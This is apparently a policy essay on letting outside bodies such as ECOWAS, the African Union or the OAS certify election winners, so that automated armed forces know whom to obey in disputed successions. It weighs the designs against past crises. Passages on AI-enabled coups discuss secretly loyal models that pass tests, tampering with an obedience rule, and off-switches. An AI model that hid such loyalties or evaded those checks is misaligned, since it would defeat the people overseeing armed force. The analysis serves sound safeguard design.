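Gbagbo went on drawing money. An aide to Ouattara, quoted in Cocks's *Ivory Coast strife draws in West Africa central bank*, put the withdrawals between 24 December and 12 January at 78 billion CFA francs, or $160 million. By 22 January the same aide put the total at 157 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *As Gbabgo seizes Central Bank assets in Ivory Coast*. If both numbers are right, the daily rate roughly doubled in the last ten days. Ouattara's camp had a motive to exaggerate, and nobody outside the bank could check the figures, because the bank published very little about its operations. The aide said Gbagbo's officials had cashed cheques on the state's account, sold treasury bills and moved central bank funds to friendly commercial banks.

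The bank's governor, Philippe-Henri Dacoury-Tabley, was an Ivorian appointed by Gbagbo. He denied refusing to carry out the ministers' decision. He argued that Gbagbo's side still ran the treasury, the customs and the tax offices, and that the bank's staff in Abidjan worked in a hostile climate. He also said he had reported the difficulties regularly and received no new instructions, according to Afrik-News' *Ivory Coast*. Part of this is credible, since Ouattara's aide also suggested that the security forces were pressing branch employees to pay out. But Dacoury-Tabley had little reason to try hard, because he owed his job to Gbagbo.

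The union's heads of state met in Bamako on 22 January 2011, with Ouattara's prime minister in Côte d'Ivoire's seat. BCEAO's *Note d'information* (2011) records that they were worried that the December decisions had not taken effect. They "noted" Dacoury-Tabley's resignation and asked Ouattara to propose a successor. According to Security Council Report's *Côte d'Ivoire*, they had forced the resignation.

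Gbagbo responded three days later by requisitioning the bank's Ivorian management and staff, according to Central Banking's *Gbagbo says he has taken control of central bank offices*. Fox News' *Gbagbo seizes Ivory Coast electricity company* reports that soldiers and military police surrounded its Abidjan headquarters. The acting governor closed every branch in the country on 26 January, but officials said Gbagbo's government had paid pensioners through the seized bank that day, according to IOL's *Ivorian rivals grapple over bank*. On 1 February the union's ministers condemned "illegal and fraudulent" transactions at the occupied branches. Most commercial banks closed in mid-February, and the banking system fell into disarray, according to the IMF's *La reprise de l’Afrique de l’Ouest menacée par la crise* (2011).

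A cash shortage may have weakened the loyalty of Gbagbo's troops, but by the time many of them deserted, they were also facing Ouattara's advancing army. The bank closures hurt ordinary savers whichever candidate they had voted for.

The ministers' ruling took effect only where someone willing to apply it controlled access to the money. That took a month and a change of governor in Dakar, and it didn't happen in Abidjan because Gbagbo's soldiers were in the building. The designers of an automated force would face the same problem, because somebody has to load the certifier's ruling into the machines. If the people and servers that do this are in the capital, a president with loyal guards can stop them. Moving the controls abroad prevents that, but also lets whoever holds them there ignore the certifier.

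### Venezuela's gold in London

The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank, where no Venezuelan president can seize it. In December 2018 the central bank's board under Maduro asked for the gold back. NZDRC's *Going for gold* recounts that the Bank of England refused after a rival board loyal to Guaidó gave contrary instructions. On 4 February 2019 the British foreign secretary recognised Guaidó as interim president until Venezuela could hold credible elections.

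Maduro's board sued. The Court of Appeal thought that Britain might have recognised Guaidó as the person entitled to the presidency while implicitly accepting that Maduro still exercised its powers. The UK Supreme Court rejected that idea in December 2021. *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021) held that, under the "one voice principle", British judges must accept the government's statement about who heads a foreign state as conclusive. They also may not give effect to Venezuelan judgments against Guaidó's appointments if those judgments rest on the view that he was not president.

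The principle produces one clear answer, which an automated force would also need. But that answer came from a minister's statement, and the judges had no power to ask whether Guaidó had won a presidential election. In *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board*, the law firm Linklaters expected the ruling to help governments that Britain recognises take control of assets in England.

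Guaidó's board never got the gold, however. It won in court again in 2022 and 2023, but Venezuela's opposition had dissolved his interim government before the second ruling. The gold stayed where it was after American forces captured Maduro in January 2026. That August, after two weeks of US-brokered talks, Delcy Rodríguez's government and the opposition agreed to seek it together to pay for rebuilding after June's earthquakes, according to Euronews' *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (2026).

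A month later the two sides were reportedly close to a deal to move the gold, by then worth about $4 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Rodríguez's government would legally control the gold and could borrow against it, but could not sell it immediately. The Bank of England said it could not act without a further court order, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*. On 28 October Rodríguez was still demanding the gold's return, according to Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026).

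For nearly eight years, outsiders have kept the gold from one claimant without delivering it to another. A country can't do without police, as it can without gold reserves, while foreign courts decide who commands them. The reported terms also show how a freeze gives foreign states leverage, since Venezuela would regain its reserves on conditions, and the country that had brokered the talks would hold them.

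### Exported weapons and their suppliers

A foreign supplier may be able to disable a weapon as well as an account. In 2014 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, proposed in *Scientific American* that manufacturers build remote kill switches into heavy military equipment. Islamic State fighters had just captured American vehicles and weapons from the Iraqi army, and Zittrain wanted a way to make captured equipment useless. A supplier could use the same switch against the government that bought the weapon if the supplier decided that government was no longer the rightful owner.

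After Washington suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it in March 2025, politicians and commentators in several allied countries asked whether the United States could also ground the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied that the aircraft has no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said it was not remote-controlled. No public evidence contradicts them. But most buyers depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Washington could make the fighters less useful over weeks or months by withholding these.

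An automated police force would probably depend on its supplier even more. Its software would need security fixes and retraining, and some of its computing might run in a data centre abroad. If the supplier's government recognised the challenger, it could forbid the company to serve a force under the incumbent's command, even if the force's rules gave outside certifiers no role. A state that rejects ECOWAS or the African Union as a certifier to keep foreigners out of its succession may still have given a foreign government a say through the maintenance contract. That government would have no duty to examine tally sheets or explain its choice.

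### Ways to influence a certifier

Governments would have much more reason to court a regional body if an army acted on its rulings. They would usually find it easier to block a ruling than to secure a favorable one. When all 15 members of the African Union's Peace and Security Council vote, a decision needs ten votes, so six members can block it. Suppose a foreign patron has a 30% chance of winning over each member, independently of the others. The patron would have about a 0.4% chance of getting the ten votes needed to name a false winner, but about a 28% chance of getting the six needed to stop the Council from naming the true one. In the ECOWAS Mediation and Security Council, four of the nine members can block a decision by staying away, because that leaves the meeting one short of a quorum.

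Members are not independent in practice, and a patron with money can win over several at once. For years Venezuela sold oil to Caribbean states on easy credit through Petrocaribe. When OAS foreign ministers considered a resolution critical of Maduro in June 2017, it received 20 votes and needed 23. Several Petrocaribe members abstained or voted against it. Some of them also sincerely opposed outside intervention, so the oil does not explain every vote.

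Money can influence the staff too. The United States is responsible for almost half of the regular dues at the OAS, and foreign donors, especially the European Union, pay for much of the African Union's peace and security work. A donor need not ask for a particular ruling if officials can guess which one would endanger their budget. Equipment can also give foreign states leverage. *Le Monde* reported in 2018 that computers in the African Union's headquarters, a building China had paid for and built, had copied data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. If a certifier's network is insecure, a foreign government could learn its ruling in advance and perhaps tamper with the evidence.

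Incumbents can also choose who judges them. In *Election Monitoring*, Daxecker and Schneider studied observer missions between 1980 and 2004 and found that leaders with a history of flawed elections, and those whose countries relied heavily on foreign aid, were more likely to have a mixture of strict and lenient observers. In Kazakhstan in 2004, European observers condemned the legislative elections while a mission from a group of former Soviet states approved them. The Kazakh electoral commission quoted the praise at length on its website and left out the harshest criticism. This strategy failed in Peru in 2000, when all three missions condemned the vote and President Alberto Fujimori later resigned after mass protests. Daxecker and Schneider add that the African Union's observers are among those with a reputation for almost never criticising an election. If a force's instructions referred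 only to "international observers", the incumbent could seek a favourable ruling by inviting lenient ones.

States can trade recognition for other things. In December 2020 the United States recognised Morocco's claim to Western Sahara as part of a deal in which Morocco established relations with Israel. A government can bargain over recognising a president in the same way, or drop a condition it had set, as the United States seemed to do over Honduras in 2009. Recognition by itself has seldom brought a claimant the loyalty of an army. If it gave a claimant control of thousands of armed machines, the claimant might offer foreign states military bases or mining rights in return for it, and would take office obligated to those that accepted.

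A regional body's silence is harder to expose than a false ruling because it leaves no text to criticise. The African Union declined to suspend Chad, and the OAS Permanent Council did not discuss Honduras's 2017 election result. If an automated force obeys the incumbent until a regional body rules against him, friendly foreign states can help him just by asking that body for more time.

A state can also use its refusal to recognise a ruler to justify attacking him. In May 1989 Panama's military leader, Manuel Noriega, had an election annulled after independent counts showed that the opposition candidate, Guillermo Endara, had won easily. American troops invaded that December, and Endara took the oath of office on an American base as the operation began. The OAS Permanent Council voted 20 to one to deplore the invasion. American courts later denied Noriega the immunity of a head of state,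 partly because the US government had never recognised him as one.

The United States made a similar argument in January 2026, when its forces seized Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. American officials called this a law-enforcement operation against a man who was not Venezuela's legitimate president. The UN Charter's ban on using force against another state has no exception for governments that others refuse to recognise, so the argument is more relevant to Maduro's immunity than to the legality of the raid. The United States then dealt with Rodríguez rather than installing González, the apparent winner of the 2024 election.

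An invader would gain a great deal if the defending army's automated forces obeyed outside rulings on who governs. If the certifier recognized a claimant friendly to the invader, those forces could already be taking orders from that claimant when the invader crossed the border. This could save lives if the ruling was right, but it would allow an almost bloodless conquest if a patron had corrupted the certifier.

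### Why a biased certifier may still help

A certifier that can be influenced in so many ways is unlikely to be wholly impartial. Chernykh and Svolik (2015), in *Third-party actors and the success of democracy*, conclude that it does not have to be, based on a formal model of how electoral commissions, courts and observers affect politicians' willingness to comply with election results. These bodies help most in close elections, where the threat of a confrontation alone does not secure compliance. A moderate bias towards the incumbent can make such a body acceptable to both him and the opposition.

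This example uses invented figures. In a very close race, each candidate is equally likely to have won. The presidency is worth 100 points to either of them, and a violent confrontation takes 15 points from each side. The incumbent claims victory whatever the count. Without a certifier, few people can be sure he is lying, and an uprising has a 30% chance of success. The opposition fights because it can expect to gain 30 points and lose 15, which leaves it with 15. The incumbent can expect 70 points less 15, or 55.

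An impartial certifier would prevent the fight. If it ruled against the incumbent, more people would join an uprising, raising its chance of success to 90%. He would leave, because staying would gain him 10 points and lose him 15. If it confirmed him, an uprising would have only a 5% chance of success, so the opposition would stay at home. But with a certifier the incumbent would keep office only half the time, which is worth 50 points, and he would not agree to one because he expects 55 points without it.

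Suppose instead that the certifier confirms him whenever he has won, and also in two out of five cases where he has lost. He now keeps office 70% of the time and expects 70 points, while the opposition expects 30. Both do better than they would by fighting. The certificate is now weaker evidence that he won, since there is a two-in-seven chance that a confirmed candidate lost. The bargain holds as long as the certificate keeps an uprising's chance of success below 15%.

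A ruling against the incumbent would still be very persuasive, because a body that leans towards him would not issue it lightly. Daxecker and Schneider describe another model by the same two political scientists, in which the same is true of observers who are reluctant to reject an incumbent's claim. But if the certifier were so biased that it always confirmed him, people would learn nothing from its certificate and the opposition would fight as before.

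The incumbent accepts the bargain because an uprising might succeed. If he had an automated army that obeyed him by default, an uprising's chance of success might fall to 2%. The opposition would give up, he could expect the full 100 points, and he would have no reason to accept a certifier that might rule against him. A country that wants an outside certifier therefore needs to agree on one before it automates its forces.

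A biased certifier would also do more damage once security forces are automated. In the example, the certifier recognizes the loser as president in one election out of five. Human soldiers and crowds could reject the most blatant of these decisions, but automated forces would enforce all of them.

### What voters make of foreign judges

Politicians may accept a certifier that voters distrust. For their 2022 book *Monitors and Meddlers*, Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather surveyed voters around elections in Tunisia, Georgia and the United States. They found that foreign involvement could raise or lower trust in an election, depending on who intervened, which party a voter supported and where the election took place.

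Research in Tunisia suggests that monitors help most when local people see them as both capable and unbiased. Foreign experts may disagree about which monitors those are. In a survey experiment after Tunisia's 2014 elections, telling people about Arab League observers increased confidence the most, although specialists have criticised the League's election observation. Voters also tend to object less to foreign interference that favours their own side.

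A certificate can be correct and still fail to persuade people. Gbagbo tried to present the foreign reaction to his defeat as a French plot, although West African leaders were among his most vocal critics. A regional body might have an advantage over Washington or Paris, but its designers should ask voters whom they trust instead of assuming that neighbours are popular. Surveys about an election also may not show whether people would tolerate armed machines acting on a foreign ruling. People who thought the certifier was corrupt might treat those machines as an occupying army.

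### The sovereignty objection

Many governments would reject outside certification as foreign interference. The OAS's founding treaty gives them a legal basis, since it denies any state or group of states the right to intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever". Mexico has objected to recognition itself since 1930, when its foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, announced that it would stop judging the legitimacy of foreign governments. He considered the practice insulting to other nations' sovereignty.

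The objection is also practical. A state's other powers ultimately depend on its command of the armed forces. If a country made that command conditional on a vote abroad, its rivals could target the vote, and they might find it easier to corrupt a few diplomats than to defeat an army.

Supporters of an outside certifier can reply that a state exercises its sovereignty by agreeing to one, as it does by signing any treaty. Gbagbo wrote the UN's role into Ivorian law before the election, so he was in a weak position to call it an intrusion after he lost. But he had accepted the idea, beginning with the Pretoria Agreement, while rebels held the north and foreign peacekeepers were in the country. Consent given under such pressure deserves less weight than consent given in peacetime. A president can also agree to something voters would have refused, so approval by referendum or a large parliamentary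 majority would make the consent more convincing. Voters must also be able to withdraw consent, even though an incumbent could abuse that right, as the military governments that left ECOWAS showed.

Relying on a certifier with many members also leaves a country less exposed to a single patron than relying on recognition by one powerful state. This protects better against false rulings than against a failure to rule. The protection is weaker where one member dominates, as the United States does in the OAS and Nigeria does in ECOWAS.

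Another reply is that incumbents capture domestic certifiers too, as the court rulings for Gbagbo and Maduro suggest. But national institutions have sometimes judged elections better than foreigners have. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the presidential election of August 2017 after international observers had largely praised the voting. In February 2020 Malawi's Constitutional Court annulled the previous year's presidential election, which observers had also judged fairly favorably. Soldiers escorted the judges to court. In either country, an automated force that followed the observers' view would have sided with an incumbent whose victory national judges later annulled.

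The case for an outside certifier is therefore stronger as a check on the national certifier than as a replacement for it. Suppose an incumbent has lost an election, and that he has a 40% chance of having captured his own court and, independently, a 20% chance of having captured the outside body. Both would wrongly name him the winner in 8% of such cases, and both would correctly name the challenger in 48%. In the other 44% they would disagree, and the force would need a further instruction.

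## Writing outside recognition into a force's rules of obedience

If a national court and an outside certifier name different presidents, an automated force needs a rule, set in advance, for how much weight the outside ruling carries. A legislature could give the ruling one of five roles. It could be enough to transfer the force's obedience to a new president, or it could be necessary for a transfer but not enough. It could be a veto that stops the force from acting against people inside the country without changing who commands it. It could break ties between named national bodies, or count as one vote among several. No state is known to have adopted any of these designs, so the claims here about how they would work are reasoning, tested against real rulings and events.

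### Five roles for an outside ruling

A certifier can be right, honestly wrong, silent or captured. Capture is worse than honest error because whoever controls the certifier can choose when it errs and in whose favour, or keep it silent.

| Role of the ruling | Certifier right | Certifier wrong | Certifier silent | Certifier captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient alone | Winner gets command even if the courts back the loser | Loser gets command and no national body can stop it | Sitting president keeps command | A foreign patron can choose the president |
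| Necessary for transfer | Handover goes ahead once national bodies agree | Lawful handover stops | Lawful handover stops | A patron can keep an incumbent in place but cannot install a newcomer |
| Veto on domestic force | Losing incumbent cannot turn the machines on protesters | Police lose their machines in a real emergency | Machines stay available to whoever commands them | A patron can disarm the police before an uprising, or protect a friendly president from a veto |
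| Tie-breaker | A split between national bodies ends with the winner in command | The split ends with the loser in command | The split continues | A patron needs a split at home before it can do anything |
| One vote among several | A correct majority becomes more likely | Other voters can outvote the error | A tie or a shortfall becomes more likely | A patron needs other votes as well |

In the earlier example, an incumbent who had lost an election had a 40% chance of having captured his own court and a 20% chance of having captured the outside body. If the outside body's ruling were enough to transfer command, the force would wrongly stay with him in 20% of such cases. If a transfer required both bodies to name the challenger, he would keep command in 52%. A legislature might prefer to require both if it feared foreign manipulation more than its own presidents, since outsiders could never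 install someone whom the court had rejected. But then even an uncontested handover would have to wait for the outside body to meet.

The veto does the least damage when it is wrong, because human police can still work while the machines are idle. But disabling the machines favours whichever side has more human fighters. In Côte d'Ivoire, the veto would have stopped an automated army from firing on crowds in Abidjan, and also from resisting the former rebels who marched on the city for Ouattara.

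If the outside certifier acts only as a tie-breaker, foreigners stay out of every election that the national bodies settle between themselves. But a tie-breaker is useless against an incumbent who has captured all of those bodies, and a patron with one ally on the electoral commission could create the split that brings the certifier in.

Voting can work the same way as a tie-breaker. Suppose the electoral commission, the constitutional court and one outside body each have a vote, and two votes are enough. In a two-candidate race where all three vote, the commission and the court decide when they agree, and the outside body decides when they disagree. The designs differ only if there are more voters, and adding outside voters helps only if they reach their decisions separately.

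### Three certifiers, or one certifier three times

Suppose three certifiers rule on a two-candidate race, and each has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of them are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If each has a 0.6 chance of speaking at all, the probability that at least two speak is

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

If two of the certifiers copy the third, the figures return to 0.1 and 0.6. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured either rate for a regional body, and such bodies have ruled on too few disputed elections for anyone to do so.

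The benefit is smaller than the first figure suggests, because a majority requires two certifiers to name the same person. If a certifier's errors are unrelated to whether it speaks, a single certifier names the right winner 54% of the time, names the wrong one 6% of the time and is silent the other 40%. If there are three independent certifiers and two must agree, the result is right 56% of the time, wrong 1% of the time and undecided 43% of the time. Extra certifiers therefore prevent most errors but do not reduce the share of cases left undecided.

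Requiring all three certifiers to agree is even safer, but slower. The betting site Polymarket's contract on the 2024 American presidential election would pay out only once the Associated Press, NBC and Fox News had all called the race. Cryptonewz (2024) reported that Fox made its call a little after 1:45 a.m. and that the contract settled just before 11 a.m. In the example, all three certifiers would issue a judgment in only 22% of cases.

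The record suggests that ECOWAS and the African Union are closer to copying each other than to judging independently when they decide who won. In Côte d'Ivoire, the UN envoy, Choi, certified Ouattara's victory on 3 December 2010, and ECOWAS recognised Ouattara on 7 December, citing that certificate. The next day the UN Security Council urged respect for the result "in view of ECOWAS' recognition" (Security Council Report, *Chronology of Events*, 2017). On 9 December the African Union endorsed the ECOWAS decision (AU Peace and Security Council, *Communique of the 252nd Meeting of the Peace and Security Council*, 2010). A machine counting endorsements would have found four, but only Choi had added up the tally sheets. The Security Council relied on ECOWAS, which relied on the UN's own envoy.

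The Gambia was a similar case. The ECOWAS and African Union commissions issued a joint communiqué with the UN's regional office on 10 December 2016, according to a UN text reproduced by UNHCR. On 19 January 2017 the Security Council endorsed the decision by ECOWAS and the African Union to recognise Barrow, and a day later the AU Peace and Security Council (2017) noted that endorsement with appreciation. In Guinea-Bissau in 2025, the head of the African Union Commission attended the ECOWAS meeting on the coup, Telegraph.ng reported, and the African Union suspended the country within hours of ECOWAS doing so, according to Channels TV.

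It was reasonable for the other bodies to rely on the one that had done the count, and a united front puts more pressure on an incumbent. But their agreement does not give a force three independent confirmations of the result.

The two organisations disagree more often about who should lead and what to do. The Institute for Security Studies' *Enhancing PSC-ECOWAS collaboration to counteract challenges* explains that ECOWAS believes it has the right to decide on crises in its own region, while the African Union expects regional blocs to answer to it. After nearly eight years, the Union had still not finished a framework for dividing the work. Nation's *Socio-economic ties apply handbrakes on ECOWAS move in Niger* reported that the two split over using force in Niger in 2023, even though Nigeria, which was leading the calls for intervention, sat on the Union's Peace and Security Council. So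 the African Union does not automatically follow ECOWAS, but they agreed on who the president was, which is all a rule of obedience would need from them.

If three certifiers copied one another in four crises out of five and were independent in the fifth, a majority would be wrong with probability 0.086 and would announce a finding with probability 0.61. Copying also makes capture easier, because a patron needs to win over only the first body to announce one. If that body is ECOWAS's Mediation and Security Council, four governments could be enough. A legislature could reduce this risk by giving a vote only to bodies that had recounted the tally sheets themselves, but only one outside body would have qualified in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, and none in The Gambia.

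### Which act counts

A country's suspension cannot transfer a force's obedience, because it does not identify anyone else to obey. It is better suited to the veto, which requires only a finding that someone has taken or kept power unlawfully. Readmission should not affect command, because the African Union has readmitted several countries while the leaders of their coups were in power.

Withdrawing recognition from an incumbent also leaves a gap before his successor is recognised. The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communique* (2017), which set the date for ending Jammeh's recognition, also stressed the duty of the security forces to place themselves "at the disposal of the democratically elected authorities". This was the closest the Union came to instructing the soldiers directly. The same text described Barrow as the newly elected president, but the Council did not call on states to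 recognise him as president until 20 January, the day after Jammeh's term ended. A human officer could put these statements together fairly easily, but a machine would have to interpret diplomatic prose, and lawyers for a rival claimant would argue for a different interpretation.

The Ivorian texts were harder to interpret. In the AU Peace and Security Council's *Communique of the 259th Meeting of the Peace and Security Council* (2011), the heads of state reaffirmed that Ouattara was president-elect, but then appointed a panel to devise an "overall political solution" within a month, with conclusions that would bind the Ivorian parties. This left it unclear whether the presidency was settled or open to negotiation. On 10 March, after the panel had reported, the heads of state reaffirmed their earlier decisions, according to the AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué of the 265th meeting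 of the peace and security council* (2011). An automated force could have misinterpreted their position during the six weeks between the two meetings.

Forecasting sites have already run into this problem, because they must state in advance what will count as proof that a candidate has won. For Venezuela's 2024 election, Manifold said it would accept whomever the National Electoral Council declared the winner, which meant Maduro. Metaculus allowed for the council's official results "or other credible sources" and also settled on Maduro, according to *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*. Polymarket's rule was nearly the same as Metaculus's, with official information as the primary source and a consensus of credible reporting also accepted. But after a dispute, the system that settles its contracts awarded this one to González, as Rekt's *Hedging Bets* recounts.

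A certifier should issue its ruling on a fixed form, separate from any communiqué. The form would list the election, the office, the winner's name, the date the winner takes command and the certifier's vote on the ruling. Only another form, adopted by the same majority, could replace it. The force would ignore everything else the certifier published, including praise, condolences and appeals for dialogue.

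### How the force knows that a message is real

In 2023 fraudsters used AI to imitate the face and voice of Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the African Union Commission, in video calls to European capitals. Global Voices' *Fraudsters impersonate African Union chair using AI* (2023) reports that the calls were ostensibly to arrange meetings, and that the Commission normally makes such requests by formal diplomatic note. Officials can telephone Addis Ababa to check whether a note is genuine. An automated force would need a check that doesn't depend on recognising a face, a voice or a letterhead.

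Digital signatures would be the obvious way to authenticate a ruling. If each of the 15 members of the African Union's Council held its own signing key, the force could require ten valid signatures, the majority the Council needs when all members vote. A forger would then have to steal ten keys. Each ruling should also carry a serial number and an expiry date so that nobody could replay an old one. But signatures cannot show whether the members voted freely, and the people who service the machines should receive and check the same message.

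An incumbent might find it easier to block a message than to forge one. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the American military to assume that most of its future operations will have poor connectivity or none. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that an autonomous system may act while cut off, faster than a commander can intervene. If a force keeps obeying the incumbent until it receives a ruling, he has a strong reason to block that ruling.

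Permission that expires would remove this incentive. The force's authority to act against people inside the country would lapse on a fixed date unless a valid ruling renewed it, so a president who cut the connection would lose the use of the force at home. A foreign enemy could also cut the connection to disable the automated police, so border defence should not depend on renewal, and a state would need enough human police to manage without the machines.

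Someone also has to load the ruling, and soldiers could prevent that, much as soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire occupied the central bank's branches. The law could give several institutions in different cities the means to load it, so that any one of them could deliver a properly signed message.

### Deadlines, and what happens while the force waits

Choi took five days after the vote to rule on the Ivorian election. ECOWAS took nine and the African Union eleven, and both could rely on his work. Two weeks from the vote is therefore a reasonable first deadline where the certifier already has the tally sheets. The certifier also needs a short second period after the national court rules, because the court may annul the election or cancel some of the votes. The final deadline should fall a week before the presidential term ends. In The Gambia, the African Union had known the result for weeks, but it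 would have missed that deadline if only a formal statement naming Barrow as president had counted. A certifier should name the winner early and specify that the transfer takes effect when the term ends.

Until the term ends, nobody disputes who is president, and silence does little harm. After that, who gains from silence depends on whom the force obeys by default. If it continues to obey the incumbent, he gains from every delay and has a motive to cause one. Polymarket might have kept its US election contract open until Inauguration Day, according to Fortune (2024), but an inauguration would be a poor fallback for an army because rivals can each hold one. Security Council Report records that on 4 December 2010 Gbagbo took an oath at the presidential palace and Ouattara took one at a hotel.

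If the force instead switched to the challenger by default, any defeated challenger would want the certifier to stay silent. If it stood down, the advantage would go to whoever had kept a few loyal units, as Davidson warns. The least bad default is to obey a caretaker named in the constitution before the election, who cannot be a candidate and serves for perhaps 90 days, long enough for a recount or a new vote. The caretaker should have no power to cause the certifier's silence.

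A caretaker can come to want to stay in office, as Guinea-Bissau's transitional rulers have. The caretaker's authority over the machines should therefore expire on the final day and not be renewable. After that, only human police and soldiers could act inside the country. This is an unsatisfactory end to the process, but it prevents anyone from gaining control of an automated army by waiting.

Restrictions on the force should begin when the campaign opens. If they began only when two people claimed the presidency, they would miss raids like those on Guatemala's electoral tribunal in 2023. From then until the inauguration, the force could:

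- defend the border against foreign troops, unless a valid ruling shows that the lawful president has invited them;
- guard power stations, hospitals and other fixed sites;
- help in floods, fires and similar emergencies;
- keep armed people, including the state's own police, out of the places where officials store and count the tally sheets.

The automated force could not arrest candidates, judges or electoral officials, break up peaceful crowds or shut down communications. Those tasks would stay with human officers, who can refuse them. Guarding the tally sheets would have mattered most in Guinea-Bissau, where the raiders also arrested the electoral commission's president, according to Channels TV. A guard can also become a siege, as happened at the Ivorian commission, so the parties' agents would need the right to enter and leave.

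### Who may change the list of certifiers

A president who expects to lose the next election will want a friendlier certifier or none. Changes to the list of certifiers should therefore need a large parliamentary majority and take effect only after the next presidential election is over, so that nobody voting on them knows for certain whom they will help.

The rule also has to be in a law that the executive cannot rewrite alone. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any point, as Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out. The government can loosen the directive as quickly as it can tighten it. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it so that AI respects the chain of command, Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb.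 The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reported.

Even a valid change in the law may not change which certifier the machines accept. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, the American military kept using Claude to process targets after a government-wide ban on it, because the model was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. If a parliament replaced one certifier with another, half the force might still accept the old one. Engineers would have to test every unit after each change, with observers from the opposition present.

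A government should not be able to escape the arrangement before the next election by leaving the organisation. ECOWAS members can leave after a year's notice, so the obedience law could keep ECOWAS on the list of certifiers until a new president had taken office, even if the country had left. But an organisation might refuse to certify an election in a former member state, or lack the access to do so, so the law should name a reserve certifier from the start. If neither acts, the ordinary deadlines and the caretaker apply.

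The regional organisation must also agree to act as certifier. Neither the African Union nor ECOWAS has offered to decide whom an army obeys, and their texts contain no procedure for doing so. A treaty between the state and the organisation could create a small panel required to issue a ruling, which would be better than relying on a council of governments that may prefer to say nothing.

### Other safeguards against AI-enabled coups

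An outside ruling would supplement the safeguards in Forethought's coup paper, but it would be slow. South Korea's constitutional crisis in December 2024 showed the need for faster checks. Martial law lasted about six hours, and several commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Even the African Union's fastest suspensions have come the day after a coup, so an outside certifier would have acted too late to help.

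For the first few hours, a force has to rely on people in its own country. Forethought proposes that autonomous weapons should follow the law, that no single person should command enough of them to stage a coup, and that their orders should need approval from several senior officials, with a possible veto for the courts. These rules are weaker when two people claim the presidency and each has a full set of appointees. A legislature could name the approvers before the campaign, draw them from different institutions, include some nominated by the opposition, and bar either claimant from replacing them until after the inauguration. An outside veto would then let a body that the president had not appointed block orders, as the courts might.

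Forethought also considers a stricter rule, under which fully autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens and human soldiers would deal with any insurrection. A state that followed this rule would have far less need for an outside certifier, because a losing president could do little at home with the machines he controlled. But the rule has an exception for foreign invaders. An automated Gambian army could have followed it in January 2017 and still fought the regional troops who had come to support Barrow. The army would have needed to identify the president to tell those troops from invaders.

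Any such rule has to cover every armed unit. Forethought notes that 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Exempting just the presidential guard would leave a large enough force outside the rule to defeat it.

Two of the paper's technical proposals apply here. It recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a finished AI model and storing copies in several safe places, so that later tampering can be detected. Parliament, the courts, the opposition and the certifier could each keep a fingerprint of the obedience rule and the list of certifiers. The paper also proposes that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that humans control and that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. If the certifier held the switch, foreign governments could disarm the country, so several national institutions should hold it instead.

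A rule requiring outside recognition doesn't help if the machines are secretly loyal to someone, because they could pass every test of the rule and still ignore it in a crisis. Forethought therefore recommends that independent auditors get access to a model's internal workings and training data, and that the military use several separate AI suppliers.

### The designs in five past crises

For ambiguous cases, Forethought advises testing a rule against as many difficult situations as possible. The table starts with five past crises. The outside body for the first four designs is the African Union in The Gambia and Guinea-Bissau, the UN envoy in Côte d'Ivoire, and the OAS in Bolivia and Venezuela. In the "necessary" design, the last national body to issue a ruling must agree with the outside body. In the voting design, the voters are the electoral commission, the highest court and two outside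 bodies (ECOWAS and the African Union, or the OAS and the UN), and a candidate needs at least two votes and more than any other candidate. Either a suspension or a finding that a president has lost his claim to office triggers the veto. "No name" means that no new president emerges and the default applies.

| Crisis | Sufficient alone | Necessary for transfer | Veto on domestic force | Tie-breaker | One vote among four |
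|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gambia, 2016–17 | Barrow, 20 January | Barrow, 20 January | From 19 January | Barrow, 20 January | Barrow, 3–0 |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2010 | Ouattara, 3 December | Gbagbo stays | From 3 December | Ouattara, 3 December | Ouattara, 3–1, by 9 December |
| Bolivia, 2019 | No name | No name | Not triggered | No name | No name; Morales has one vote |
| Venezuela, 2024 | No name | Maduro stays | Not triggered | Maduro; no tie to break | Maduro, 2–0 |
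| Guinea-Bissau, 2025 | No name | No name | From 28 November | No name | No name; nobody has a vote |

The rulings are historical, and the force's responses follow from the definitions. The certifiers might have behaved differently if armies had depended on them, since everyone involved would have lobbied them harder. The five elections are also among the most difficult of recent years. In an ordinary election the national bodies agree, so a certifier used only as a tie-breaker would have nothing to do.

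Making the outside ruling necessary is the weakest design in the table, because it would have let a ruling by Gbagbo's own Constitutional Council keep him in command. The other three designs that can transfer command give the same answers in The Gambia and Côte d'Ivoire. Of these, the tie-breaker gives foreigners the least power, so it is the best choice for deciding who commands. The veto is useful in Guinea-Bissau, where every other design fails because no one was named as the rightful commander. A legislature could combine the tie-breaker and the veto, requiring a certificate to break a tie but letting a suspension alone stop the machines from acting against the public.

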